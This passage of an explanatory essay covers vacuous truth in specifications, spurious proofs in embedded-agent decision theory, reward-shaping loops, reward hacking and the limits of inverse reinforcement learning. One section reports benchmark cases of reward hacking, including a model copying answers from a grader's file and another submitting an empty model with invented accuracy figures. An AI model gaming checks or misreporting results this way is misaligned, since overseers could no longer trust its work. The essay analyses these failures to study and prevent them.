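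In the worst case, the running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification, as it does in ordinary synthesis from temporal logic. The more important drawback is that the designer has to accept a ranking that the original implication did not contain. For example, this method ranks satisfying the guarantees above helping the environment satisfy the assumptions. That seems right for a robot whose assumptions are about how often people call it, but less so if one of them is that nobody is standing in its way.

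### Vacuity checking

Engineers also look for vacuous truth after they have built a system. *Vacuity checking* tests whether part of a specification affects whether the system satisfies it. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives a standard definition: a formula is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula would not affect the result. It also quotes a 2001 report by Beer and colleagues that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new hardware design, and that these passes always reveal a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

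For a rule of the form "whenever A happens, B follows", the simplest check is whether A ever happens. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) does this by creating a second formula, "A never happens", and flagging any behaviour that satisfies it. This check would flag the silent robot because its two assumptions never hold together.

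The same problem arises when an agent learns its behaviour. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) uses FrozenLake, a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The specification also says that if the agent ever enters a square called "act", it must later visit one called "reset". Two eight-move paths reach the goal. One goes through "act" and then "reset", and the other avoids "act". Both satisfy the specification and earn the same reward, but only the first involves a reset.

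Bacchiani distinguishes between successful paths by supposing that "reset" cannot be visited and checking whether each path would still satisfy the specification. The path that avoids "act" would, so the reset clause made no difference to it. The *vacuity score* of a policy is the proportion of its successful runs to which the reset clause made no difference.

For instance, suppose the delivery robot must report anything it breaks. If it satisfies its specification in 90 runs out of 100, and in 9 of those 90 it breaks something and reports it, the vacuity score of the reporting rule is 1 − 9/90 = 0.9. The robot broke nothing in the other 81, which suggests that it drives carefully, but we have seen only nine examples of honest reporting. A high score can therefore indicate a careful robot as well as a loophole. Bacchiani also computes the lowest score that any sufficiently successful policy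 could have, which shows whether the environment forces the clause to be vacuous or the agent has learned to avoid triggering it.

Bacchiani proves that it can be misleading to test whether a clause influenced training by weakening the clause, retraining and comparing the results. A policy that always satisfies the stronger specification also always satisfies the weaker one, so if the reward depends only on satisfaction, that policy is optimal for both. Any difference between the two trained agents may then come from how the learner happened to break a tie.

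Automated mathematics has a similar problem. In the programming language Lean, a small trusted program called the kernel checks proofs. The kernel can confirm that a theorem follows from its hypotheses, but anything follows from hypotheses that contradict each other. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem from the benchmark CombiBench that assumed a sequence had no period smaller than a certain number. Lean could trivially prove that the sequence did have a smaller period, so anybody could "solve" the problem by deriving a contradiction. The paper's automatic checks found 398 provable defects in 13 versions of five benchmarks. These include false statements and unsafe axioms as well as vacuous theorems, and some are the same defect repeated in different versions.

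*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test for this that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, and the hypotheses are probably contradictory. The researchers added the test after a translated theorem about the zeros of Fresnel integrals passed a faithfulness check even though its hypotheses could not all be true.

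Training can make models seek out such loopholes. *SpecRL* (2026) trains a model to write specifications for programs, and a verifier checks that each program meets its specification. The model could write "requires false", a precondition that no input meets, so that every program satisfies the specification. Without a safeguard, this could score higher than a serious attempt that the verifier rejects. *SpecRL* therefore gives such specifications a reward of zero. This works for patterns the designers can list, but a contradiction between two long hypotheses is harder to recognise than the word "false".

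### Chisholm's paradox

Vacuous truth also causes trouble in rules about what to do after breaking another rule. Roderick Chisholm described the problem in 1963, using a man who ought to help his neighbours and to tell them that he is coming. Here is a version for the robot:

1. The robot ought to deliver the parcel.
2. It ought to be that if the robot delivers the parcel, it sends a message that it is coming.
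3. If the robot doesn't deliver the parcel, it ought not to send the message.
4. The robot doesn't deliver the parcel.

These statements seem consistent and seem not to follow from one another. Standard deontic logic can express a conditional duty in two ways. Either the whole conditional is obligatory ("it is obligatory that if A then B"), or only its second half is ("if A, then B is obligatory"). Every combination of these two forms makes the statements inconsistent or makes one of them follow from another.

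| Obligatory part of statement 2 | Obligatory part of statement 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| whole conditional | second half | contradiction |
| second half | second half | 2 follows from 4 |
| whole conditional | whole conditional | 3 follows from 1 |
| second half | whole conditional | 2 follows from 4, and 3 from 1 |

In the first row, statements 1 and 2 imply that sending the message is obligatory, while 3 and 4 imply that not sending it is obligatory. The four statements are therefore inconsistent, because the logic has an axiom against conflicting obligations.

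In the second row, the robot doesn't deliver, so "if the robot delivers, the message is obligatory" is vacuously true, and so is "if the robot delivers, breaking the vase is obligatory". In the third row, the vacuous truth is inside the obligation. Delivering is obligatory, and "the robot delivers" implies "if the robot doesn't deliver, it sends no message", so by inheritance that conditional is obligatory too. By the same reasoning, it is obligatory that if the robot doesn't deliver, it breaks the vase.

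The usual repair is to stop using the material conditional for conditional duties. Instead, we look at the best outcome among those in which the condition holds, as with sweeping up the broken vase. Suppose the outcomes, from best to worst, are a delivery with a message, neither, a delivery without a message, and a message without a delivery. The best outcome overall includes a delivery. Among outcomes with a delivery, the best includes a message, and among outcomes without a delivery, the best has no message. The first three statements are all true on this reading, and no absurd duty to break the vase follows.

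The four statements don't specify when a failure becomes settled, so the designer still has to decide which duty applies now. If the robot is only running late, it should probably deliver the parcel and send the message. Once the building has closed, it should send nothing.

This repair also requires at least one outcome in which the condition is true. An agent that is certain it won't take an action has no such outcome to consider.

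### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. It should obviously take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use this *five-and-ten problem* to show what can go wrong when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. Their agent is a program that knows its own code and the code of its world. The world pays 10 if the agent takes 10, and 5 if it takes 5.

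The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes 5. If it finds none before its time runs out, it takes 10.

If an agent choosing between 5 and 10 takes 5, then "if I take 10, I get 0" is vacuously true, and so is "if I take 10, I get a million". A proof that the agent takes 5 is enough to prove both. An agent that compares its options using such statements can therefore find support for any choice.

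Demski and Garrabrant's agent always takes 5 if it searches for long enough. This follows from *Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to proof systems that can describe their own proofs, such as *Peano arithmetic*, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

By Löb's theorem, a trustworthy system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. This is odd, because we would expect such a system to endorse the conditional for every P. The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself.

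1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".
2. If L is provable, the system can check the proof, so it can also prove "L is provable". Combining this with L gives a proof of P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
3. We assumed that the system can prove "if P is provable, then P". Together with step 2, this gives "if L is provable, then P", which is equivalent to L. The system has now proved L.
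4. Since it can verify that L is provable, it can use L to prove P.

### A proof that makes itself true

Vladimir Slepnev's post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* applies the theorem to an agent that gets its proofs from another program. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen in advance.) The example has three programs and one statement:

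- **U**, the world, pays 5 if the agent outputs 1, and 10 if it outputs anything else.
- **A**, the agent, receives a proof and checks it. If it is a valid proof that some action pays a certain amount and every other action pays no more, A outputs that action. Otherwise A decides in some other way.
- **Q** searches through all possible proofs for a proof of X, and passes it to A.
- **X** is the statement "if A outputs 1, U pays 5, and if A doesn't output 1, U pays at most 5".

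X and Q refer to each other. Programmers can arrange this with *quining*, a technique that gives a program access to its own code.

1. Suppose X is provable. Q searches all proofs, so it eventually finds a proof of X and passes it to A.
2. A confirms that the proof is valid and that it recommends action 1, so A outputs 1.
3. U therefore pays 5, which makes the first half of X true.
4. The second half of X is about what happens if A doesn't output 1. A does output 1, so the second half is vacuously true.
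5. So if X is provable, X is true. Steps 1 to 4 only trace what the programs do, so the proof system can carry them out as well.
6. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.
7. Q therefore finds a proof of X, and A outputs 1 and gets 5 when it could have had 10.

Every step is valid, and X is true. But the agent wrongly treats the second half of X as information about what it would get by acting differently. Slepnev concludes that an agent can't rely on just any source of valid proofs, because valid proofs can make it choose arbitrary actions.

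Demski and Garrabrant's agent can find such a proof through its own search, without a malicious helper. The same argument works if we replace X with "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0". They call the result a *spurious proof*. Thinking for longer doesn't help the agent, because its mistaken belief about the $10 leads it to take the $5, which makes the belief vacuously true.

### The chicken rule

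The *chicken rule* makes an agent take any action that it can prove it won't take. This rule blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem.

1. Suppose the agent could prove that if it takes 10, it gets 0.
2. From the code of the world, it can also prove that if it takes 10, it gets 10.
3. It can't get both amounts, so the two proofs together show that it doesn't take 10.
4. By the chicken rule, it then takes 10, so the system has proved something false.

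If the proof system is sound (it proves only true statements), no such spurious proof exists within the range the agent checks. This works only if the agent looks for proofs about its own action before comparing payoffs, and searches far enough to find the combined proof in step 3.

A sound agent never has to act on the rule. But if a designer gives the robot a false axiom, the robot might prove that it won't drive down the stairs, and the rule would then make it drive down them. The rule also makes some safety checks impossible. If engineers could prove from the robot's own axioms that it never chooses to drive down the stairs, and the proof were short enough for the robot to find, the robot would drive down them. The engineers would have to remove the action from the robot's list of options instead.

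A commenter on Garrabrant's post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that an idealised agent doesn't need the chicken rule if it has a halting oracle (an imaginary device that can determine whether any program ever stops). The commenter infers that the problem lies in the approximation and not in the ideal theory. This is more reassuring for theorists than for engineers, since every agent that anyone can build is an approximation.

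### Trusting the shortest proof

Another idea is to trust the shortest proof. This gives the right answer in the original five-and-ten problem, because the proof that taking 5 pays 5 and taking 10 pays 10 is only a few steps long.

However, Slepnev shows that it can easily fail. Suppose U performs a long, complicated calculation before it pays the 10. An honest proof now has to include the calculation, but the spurious proof can leave it out because that proof concerns a branch that never runs. The spurious proof therefore stays about the same length and can become the shorter one. If the complicated branch paid 0 instead, the agent might make the right choice because of a spurious proof, and a test of its behaviour would not reveal the fault.

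Garrabrant conjectured informally that proof length could still help identify what would really follow from an action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world where action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves that it yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Nearly all mathematicians think Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 would intuitively yield 10, but Peano arithmetic can prove that it would yield 0.

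1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get 0. Then arithmetic is consistent, because otherwise the payment would be 0.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if arithmetic proves that action 1 pays 10, so such a proof exists.
3. Arithmetic can verify that this proof exists, so it can also prove that the agent takes action 1. It can therefore prove that the agent gets 10, and hence that arithmetic is consistent.
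4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. This contradicts step 1.
5. So if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0.

If we limit the length of the proofs that the agent considers, this argument remains short. Arithmetic can now also prove that action 1 yields 10, but only by a proof beyond the agent's limit, since a shorter one would have made the agent take action 1. Trusting the shorter proof therefore gives the wrong answer. Even the longer proof isn't the one we want, because it only shows, by running the agent, that the agent takes action 2, and then concludes vacuously that action 1 yields 10.

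The post traces the error to step 2, which reasons backwards from the action to its cause. When we ask what would happen if the robot took the lift, we normally keep the past fixed and look at the consequences of taking the lift. Causal models do this by cutting the links between an action and its causes. The post argues that nobody yet has a good equivalent for logical proofs.

### Random exploration

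Probabilities don't remove the problem by themselves. As with Jeffrey's desirability, the average payoff of taking the $10 is undefined if the agent is certain it won't take the money. If the agent is slightly uncertain, the average is defined but may not be sensible. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it would be malfunctioning if it did. If that is its only reason for going left, it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

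Garrabrant shows that learning may not help either. He considers a *logical inductor*, which sets its probabilities like prices in a market where traders bet on statements. Suppose a rich trader bets that if the agent takes 10, it will get very little. The bet is void if the agent takes 5. The trader's bets lead the agent to take 5, so the trader never loses money and can make the same bet the next day.

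*Epsilon-exploration* forces the agent to take each action with a small probability, epsilon, so that it gets evidence about all of them. The trader then loses money, and Garrabrant's agent learns to take the $10 nearly all the time. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it may treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices.

The drawback is that some actions are too dangerous to try. If the robot has a one in a thousand chance of driving down the stairs at each decision, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand decisions.

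A less obvious drawback, which Garrabrant considers more serious, is that an action taken at random can have different effects from the same action taken by choice. Suppose the agent receives whatever it takes, plus $100 times the probability that a predictor assigned to its taking the $5. The predictor knows how the agent usually behaves but can't predict when it will explore. If the agent takes the $5 in 99% of cases, it gets $104 each time it does and $109 when it explores by taking the $10. It therefore learns to prefer the $10, but once it takes the $10 in 99% of cases, it usually gets only $11.

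In Demski and Garrabrant's more familiar example, a job applicant might profit from a single theft that nobody could have predicted, but an employer who is a good judge of character won't hire someone who steals as a policy.

### AIXI as part of its own world

AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers all computable environments, normally avoids these problems by treating its actions as inputs from outside the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant called *joint AIXI*, which predicts its actions and observations as a single sequence, so its actions count as evidence about what kind of world it lives in.

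This can provably prevent joint AIXI from learning even a trivial environment in which each observation copies the last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct observations so far shrinks towards zero. The probability ordinary AIXI assigns to them always stays above a fixed positive number.

The result is limited because it assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, and no program could compute the sequence. Joint AIXI might never act that way, and Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would behave well when it chooses its own actions. They also find a partial repair. The distribution in joint AIXI's beliefs leaves some probability for the sequence stopping. If we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, it eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Random environments remain an open problem.

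*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that joint AIXI is meant to illustrate such failures, not to solve them. Wyeth and Hutter favour *reflective AIXI*, which uses a special oracle so that the agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. The agent can then include itself among the things it predicts, and there is no reason to treat its actions as if an adversary had chosen them. Reflective AIXI's main limitation is that it assumes unlimited computation.

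### What an account of counterfactuals would have to provide

A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would happen if something false were true. Demski and Garrabrant use the $10 note problem to show that nobody can fully explain how an agent should work out the consequences of its actions, even when it knows everything else about the situation. They are not worried that intelligent machines will actually get stuck on it.

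At a minimum, an account of counterfactuals should give each available action a definite and sensible value, even if the agent can prove that it won't take that action. The account therefore has to handle logically impossible suppositions, which most existing accounts can't do. The value should not depend on which proof the agent finds first, and it should reflect the action's effects rather than what the action would reveal about the agent's reasons. The agent also has to be able to work out the value itself, using limited computation.

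An absurd belief about an untaken action can be harmless. Someone who knows that they will take the $10 might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5," but they still rank the $5 lower, so they choose correctly. The formal agent's absurd belief is about the better option, and it keeps the agent from taking that option and learning what it would receive.

An outside observer can easily solve the five-and-ten problem by replacing the agent with a program that always takes 10, running the world to see that it pays 10, and then doing the same for 5. Neither result is vacuous, because the replacement program takes the action being evaluated. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that this method requires us to have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which they regard as most of the difficulty.

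The division is especially unclear when the world contains copies of the agent. Suppose two robots with identical programs each decide whether to share a charger or grab it. Each does better by grabbing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both share than if both grab. Grabbing looks better if we replace the program in only one robot, while sharing looks better if we replace it in both. An account of counterfactuals has to specify which replacement to use when evaluating a robot's options.

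## Rewards that favour loops and behaviour that fits opposite values

An agent can correctly predict the consequences of all its actions and still behave uselessly, because the behaviour that earns the highest total reward may be something the designer never meant to encourage. A related problem arises when someone tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, since very different rewards may explain the same behaviour equally well.

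### A loop that beats the goal

Suppose the delivery robot is at the customer's door, where handing over the parcel pays 5 and ends the run. To guide the robot, its designer also pays 1 for each step that brings it closer to the customer, and nothing for a step away. The customer happens to be sitting just behind the wall of a dead-end alcove beside the door, so rolling into the alcove counts as a step closer, although the robot can't deliver from there. With a discount of 0.9, each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as it would have one step earlier. Rolling in and out of the alcove forever is then worth

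1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.81² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

This is more than the 5 for delivering at once. One trip into the alcove followed by a delivery is worth 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05, so each time the robot returns to the door, it does better by going round again, and it never delivers. Unlike a preference cycle, this behaviour is consistent, because every plan has a definite total and the loop has the highest.

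Raising the reward for delivery to 6 would fix this case. But if the discount factor were 0.99, the loop would be worth about 50, and without discounting its value would have no limit.

Loops like this have appeared in experiments. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 report by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent in a boat-racing game that circled to collect bonuses instead of following the track.

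### Potential-based shaping

Designers add rewards for progress because an agent that gets paid only at the end may take very long to find the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that never changes which policies are best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might reflect how close the state is to the goal. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

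γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. If the alcove has a potential of 1 and the door a potential of 0, rolling in earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 and rolling out earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The second reward comes one step later, so a round trip is worth 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. The loop now earns nothing, and the robot delivers the parcel for 5.

The general proof works by cancellation.

1. The first step, from s₀ to s₁, adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀).
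2. The second step counts for γ times as much, so it adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). This cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first step.
3. Later steps cancel in the same way, so after T steps the extra rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).
4. If the run continues forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and this depends on where the agent started but not on what it did.

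Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that the extra reward must have this form if the designer wants a guarantee that holds for any environment and any original rewards.

The proof needs more care when runs can end, because, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out, the potential of the final state can then change the best policy. Suppose the alcove has a potential of 6, and the robot gets stuck if it enters, which ends the run. Entering earns 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and the robot never takes the step out that would cancel this reward, so getting stuck earns more than delivering. The usual solution is to give every final state a potential of zero.

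*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the common claim that a loop earns no extra reward under this method. If the door has a potential of −10 and the alcove −9, each round trip earns 1.9, and looping forever earns a discounted total of 10. But delivering the parcel earns the same 10 in one step, plus the 5 for the delivery itself, so the robot gains nothing by looping.

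A good potential estimates how much reward the agent can still get from each state. With a perfect estimate, the agent could find the best action by looking only one step ahead. The designer can improve the estimate during training if each step uses the current potential for the state the agent leaves and the updated one for the state it enters. Bahrpeyma warns that the guarantee may not cover common training methods that store old steps and reuse them after the potential has changed.

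Potential-based shaping also preserves any faults in the original reward. If the task itself had given a reward of 1 for each step closer, the loop would still be the best policy whatever potentials the designer chose.

### Adding the same number to every step

Adding the same constant to every reward can reverse which behaviour is best. Suppose the robot receives −1 at each step until it delivers, and delivery takes three steps. Delivering gives a discounted total of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71, while wandering forever gives −10, so the robot delivers. If the designer adds 2 to the reward at every step, the totals become 2.71 and 10, and the robot avoids the customer. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes the same reversal for any task that ends when the agent reaches a goal.

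The constant adds more to long runs than to short ones. If all possible runs from a given state have the same length, as in tasks with a fixed time limit, every policy gains equally and their ranking doesn't change. We can also see the reversal as a case of the final-state problem. Adding 2 per step is the same as giving every state a potential of −20, since 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2. This is safe only if the finished state has the same potential, which would mean giving the robot 2 per step forever after it delivers.

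This matters when a system learns its reward from people's judgements. In a common method, people see two short clips of behaviour and pick the better one, and the system looks for rewards whose totals agree with their choices. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so people's choices contain no information about the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that the constant can still determine whether the agent should finish its task. One fix is to treat a finished run as continuing forever in a state where the reward is always 0. Another is to make every run the same length.

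Mistakes about endings can also be hard to notice in tests. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for reward learning, includes one in which the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or end the run early by moving to a third. The reward for each step is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that is biased towards stopping early does well when the reward is −1 and badly when it is +1. A developer who tests it only on tasks where finishing quickly is right could mistake the bias for skill.

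### When is an imperfect reward safe?

The previous results assume that the designer starts with the right reward and changes it. Usually the designer can write down only an approximation, or *proxy*, of what they want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when an agent can safely maximise a proxy. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy but lower the true reward.

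The example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The table lists the reward for each room in that order. We assume for now that the robot definitely cleans or definitely ignores each room.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes: the proxy prefers the attic to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no |
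| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen |

Leaving details out of the proxy is safe here if, in total, they matter no more than any single thing the proxy includes.

This stops working once the robot can choose at random. In the first row, where the proxy ignores the kitchen, cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90% of the time scores 1.9 on the true reward and 0.9 on the proxy. The second policy is therefore better on the true reward but worse on the proxy, which makes the pair hackable.

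Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies as equal and so gives no guidance. The theorem holds for any environment with finitely many states and actions.

The argument is simplest if an agent can toss a biased coin at the start of a run to choose which of two policies to follow. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither ranks all policies as equal.

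1. Some policy is best by both rewards, and some policy is worst by both. Otherwise they would disagree about the candidates for best or worst.
2. Consider mixtures that follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the value of the mixture rises steadily by both rewards.
3. For any other policy, one value of λ gives an equally good mixture by the first reward, and one value gives an equally good mixture by the second.
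4. If these values differ, take a λ halfway between them. This mixture is better than the policy by one reward and worse by the other, so the pair is hackable.
5. The two values must therefore be the same for every policy. Both rewards rank policies by this value, so their rankings are identical.

A different proof covers agents that choose at random separately at each step.

#### What restricting the policies changes

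The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, as training should discard the rest. It applies to the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best score, however small. It also applies to the set of almost deterministic policies, such as those that take their most likely action at least 99% of the time. The proof requires only that a set contain all the small variations around some policy, and each of these sets does.

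The result changes if only finitely many policies are possible, for instance when the agent isn't allowed to choose at random. A safe proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't completely flat then always exists. We can find one by gradually altering the true reward until two policies with different rewards first tie. At that point, no pair of policies has reversed its order.

However, such proxies may leave out very little. Skalse and colleagues examine a world with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Any reward function that gives three of them equal value gives all four equal value.

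Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is very strict, since a pair can be hackable even if the only disagreement involves behaviour that training would never find. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process, so it hardly matters that its proxy would give no credit for doing so. The theorem therefore shows that a proxy can almost never have an absolute guarantee against hacking, but not that training on it will go wrong.

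*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to engineers' concerns. It requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. By this standard, the cleaning robot that ignores the kitchen is acceptable if it replaces one that cleaned only the attic. This weaker definition also makes positive results possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to prove that a repaired reward is not hackable, under the assumptions of its theorem.

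### Exploited rewards in current models

Developers often train language models to write code and use tools by rewarding them when an automatic check accepts their work. The check is a proxy for doing the task. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that could be solved honestly but also offered shortcuts. The share of cases in which a model exploited a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

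In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log for certain identifiers. An honest solution takes about eight tool calls. o3 instead found a file that belonged to the grading program and copied the answers from it in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a classifier. It read the script that checked submissions, noticed that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file and invented accuracy figures.

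DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and initial training as DeepSeek-R1-Zero but exploited shortcuts in only 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on imitating examples. The comparison supports the idea that optimising a checkable reward encourages exploits, but it can't isolate the cause because the models' later training also differed in other ways. Thaman ran each model on only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so small differences between models are unreliable.

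Simple changes to the environment, such as removing access to the grader's files, reduced exploits by 5.7 percentage points (87.7% in relative terms) without reducing success. Without access to those files, o3 solved the log task honestly. Such changes restrict the set of policies in practice, because the proxy stays the same but the agent can no longer carry out some of the policies that exploit it. The protection depends on the designer finding the shortcuts first. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

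The models in that benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, but the behaviour has not disappeared. Gui (2026) tested newer coding models in *Coding or Cheating?* and found that nearly all of them tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems.

### A reward of zero explains everything

Because rewards are hard to write, a machine could instead learn them by watching people. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines *inverse reinforcement learning* as the problem of finding a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

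The robot might watch a human courier who carries every parcel to the customer's door. Her behaviour is optimal for a given reward if, in every state, her action leads on average to at least as much future reward as any other action would. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives this condition for rewards that depend only on the state. If the reward is zero everywhere, the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which holds for every action. A reward of zero therefore fits the courier's behaviour perfectly, but it would fit equally well if she delivered nothing.

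Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. A reward of zero everywhere fails this test because it gives a margin of zero. The designer also has to limit the size of the rewards, since doubling them all would double the margin.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the objection that such methods treat the demonstration as clearly better than every alternative. If the courier likes the lift and the stairs equally and happens to take the lift, the rule favours rewards that make the stairs much worse.

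### Opposite values behind the same behaviour

The margin rule also assumes that the courier chooses well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy if applying p to R produces that policy.

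Compatibility with a policy does not by itself rule out any reward, because for any reward and any policy there is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. The table shows four explanations of the same courier's behaviour.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What a machine acting on this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| parcels delivered (R) | picks the best plan | help with deliveries |
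| parcels not delivered (−R) | picks the worst plan | prevent deliveries |
| nothing (0) | follows fixed habits | anything |
| to take exactly the actions she takes | picks the action that pays most right now | keep everything as it is |

The first two rows predict identical behaviour because reversing both the reward and the planner cancels out, like multiplying by −1 twice. Yet every outcome that is good under the first explanation is bad under the second. More observation can't show which explanation is right, because the ambiguity remains even when the machine already knows exactly what the person would do in every state, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

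It also leaves the machine with no safe policy. Suppose the machine can deliver a parcel or destroy it, and one action is worth 1 to the courier and the other −1, with no way to determine which is which. If the machine picks the wrong one, it falls short of the best result by 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected shortfall to 1, and no policy can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the machine does, some reward makes its shortfall at least half of the largest possible one.

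### Why simplicity doesn't decide

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation favours the wrong ones, even though it is a natural response to the second explanation in the table, which seems contrived. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that describes something.

1. Any compatible pair contains enough information to reproduce the courier's policy, since we only have to apply the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
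2. Once we have the policy, a very short program can build the last two explanations in the table. For the third, it sets the reward to zero and uses a planner that always outputs the policy. For the fourth, it pays 1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for everything else.
3. These degenerate explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. A sensible explanation has to contain more. It needs to specify which of the courier's actions are mistakes, how large her biases are and when they occur.

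Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few more symbols, so simplicity can't distinguish R from −R either. If the two are equally likely, every plan has an expected reward of zero, so keeping both possibilities open doesn't help by itself.

In a typical version of this approach, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's initial probability. If the sensible explanation needs 20 more bits than a degenerate one, it starts about a million times less likely. The evidence never changes this ratio, since both explanations predict the same behaviour.

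The weakest step is the fourth, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture. They support it by pointing out how much detail a full account of human bias would need. For example, it would have to give the size of the effect that irrelevant numbers have on what each person will pay for each product. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for separating preferences from mistakes. These points make the conjecture plausible, but a surprisingly short theory of human error could still refute it.

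The other steps depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the right explanation has the shortest possible code, but its inventor would already have to know the right explanation.

### Observing several environments

Even if we know the courier plans well, her behaviour doesn't determine her reward exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that behaviour in one environment identifies the reward only up to a potential. Potential-based shaping rewards don't change behaviour, so they are safe to add but impossible to detect by watching behaviour.

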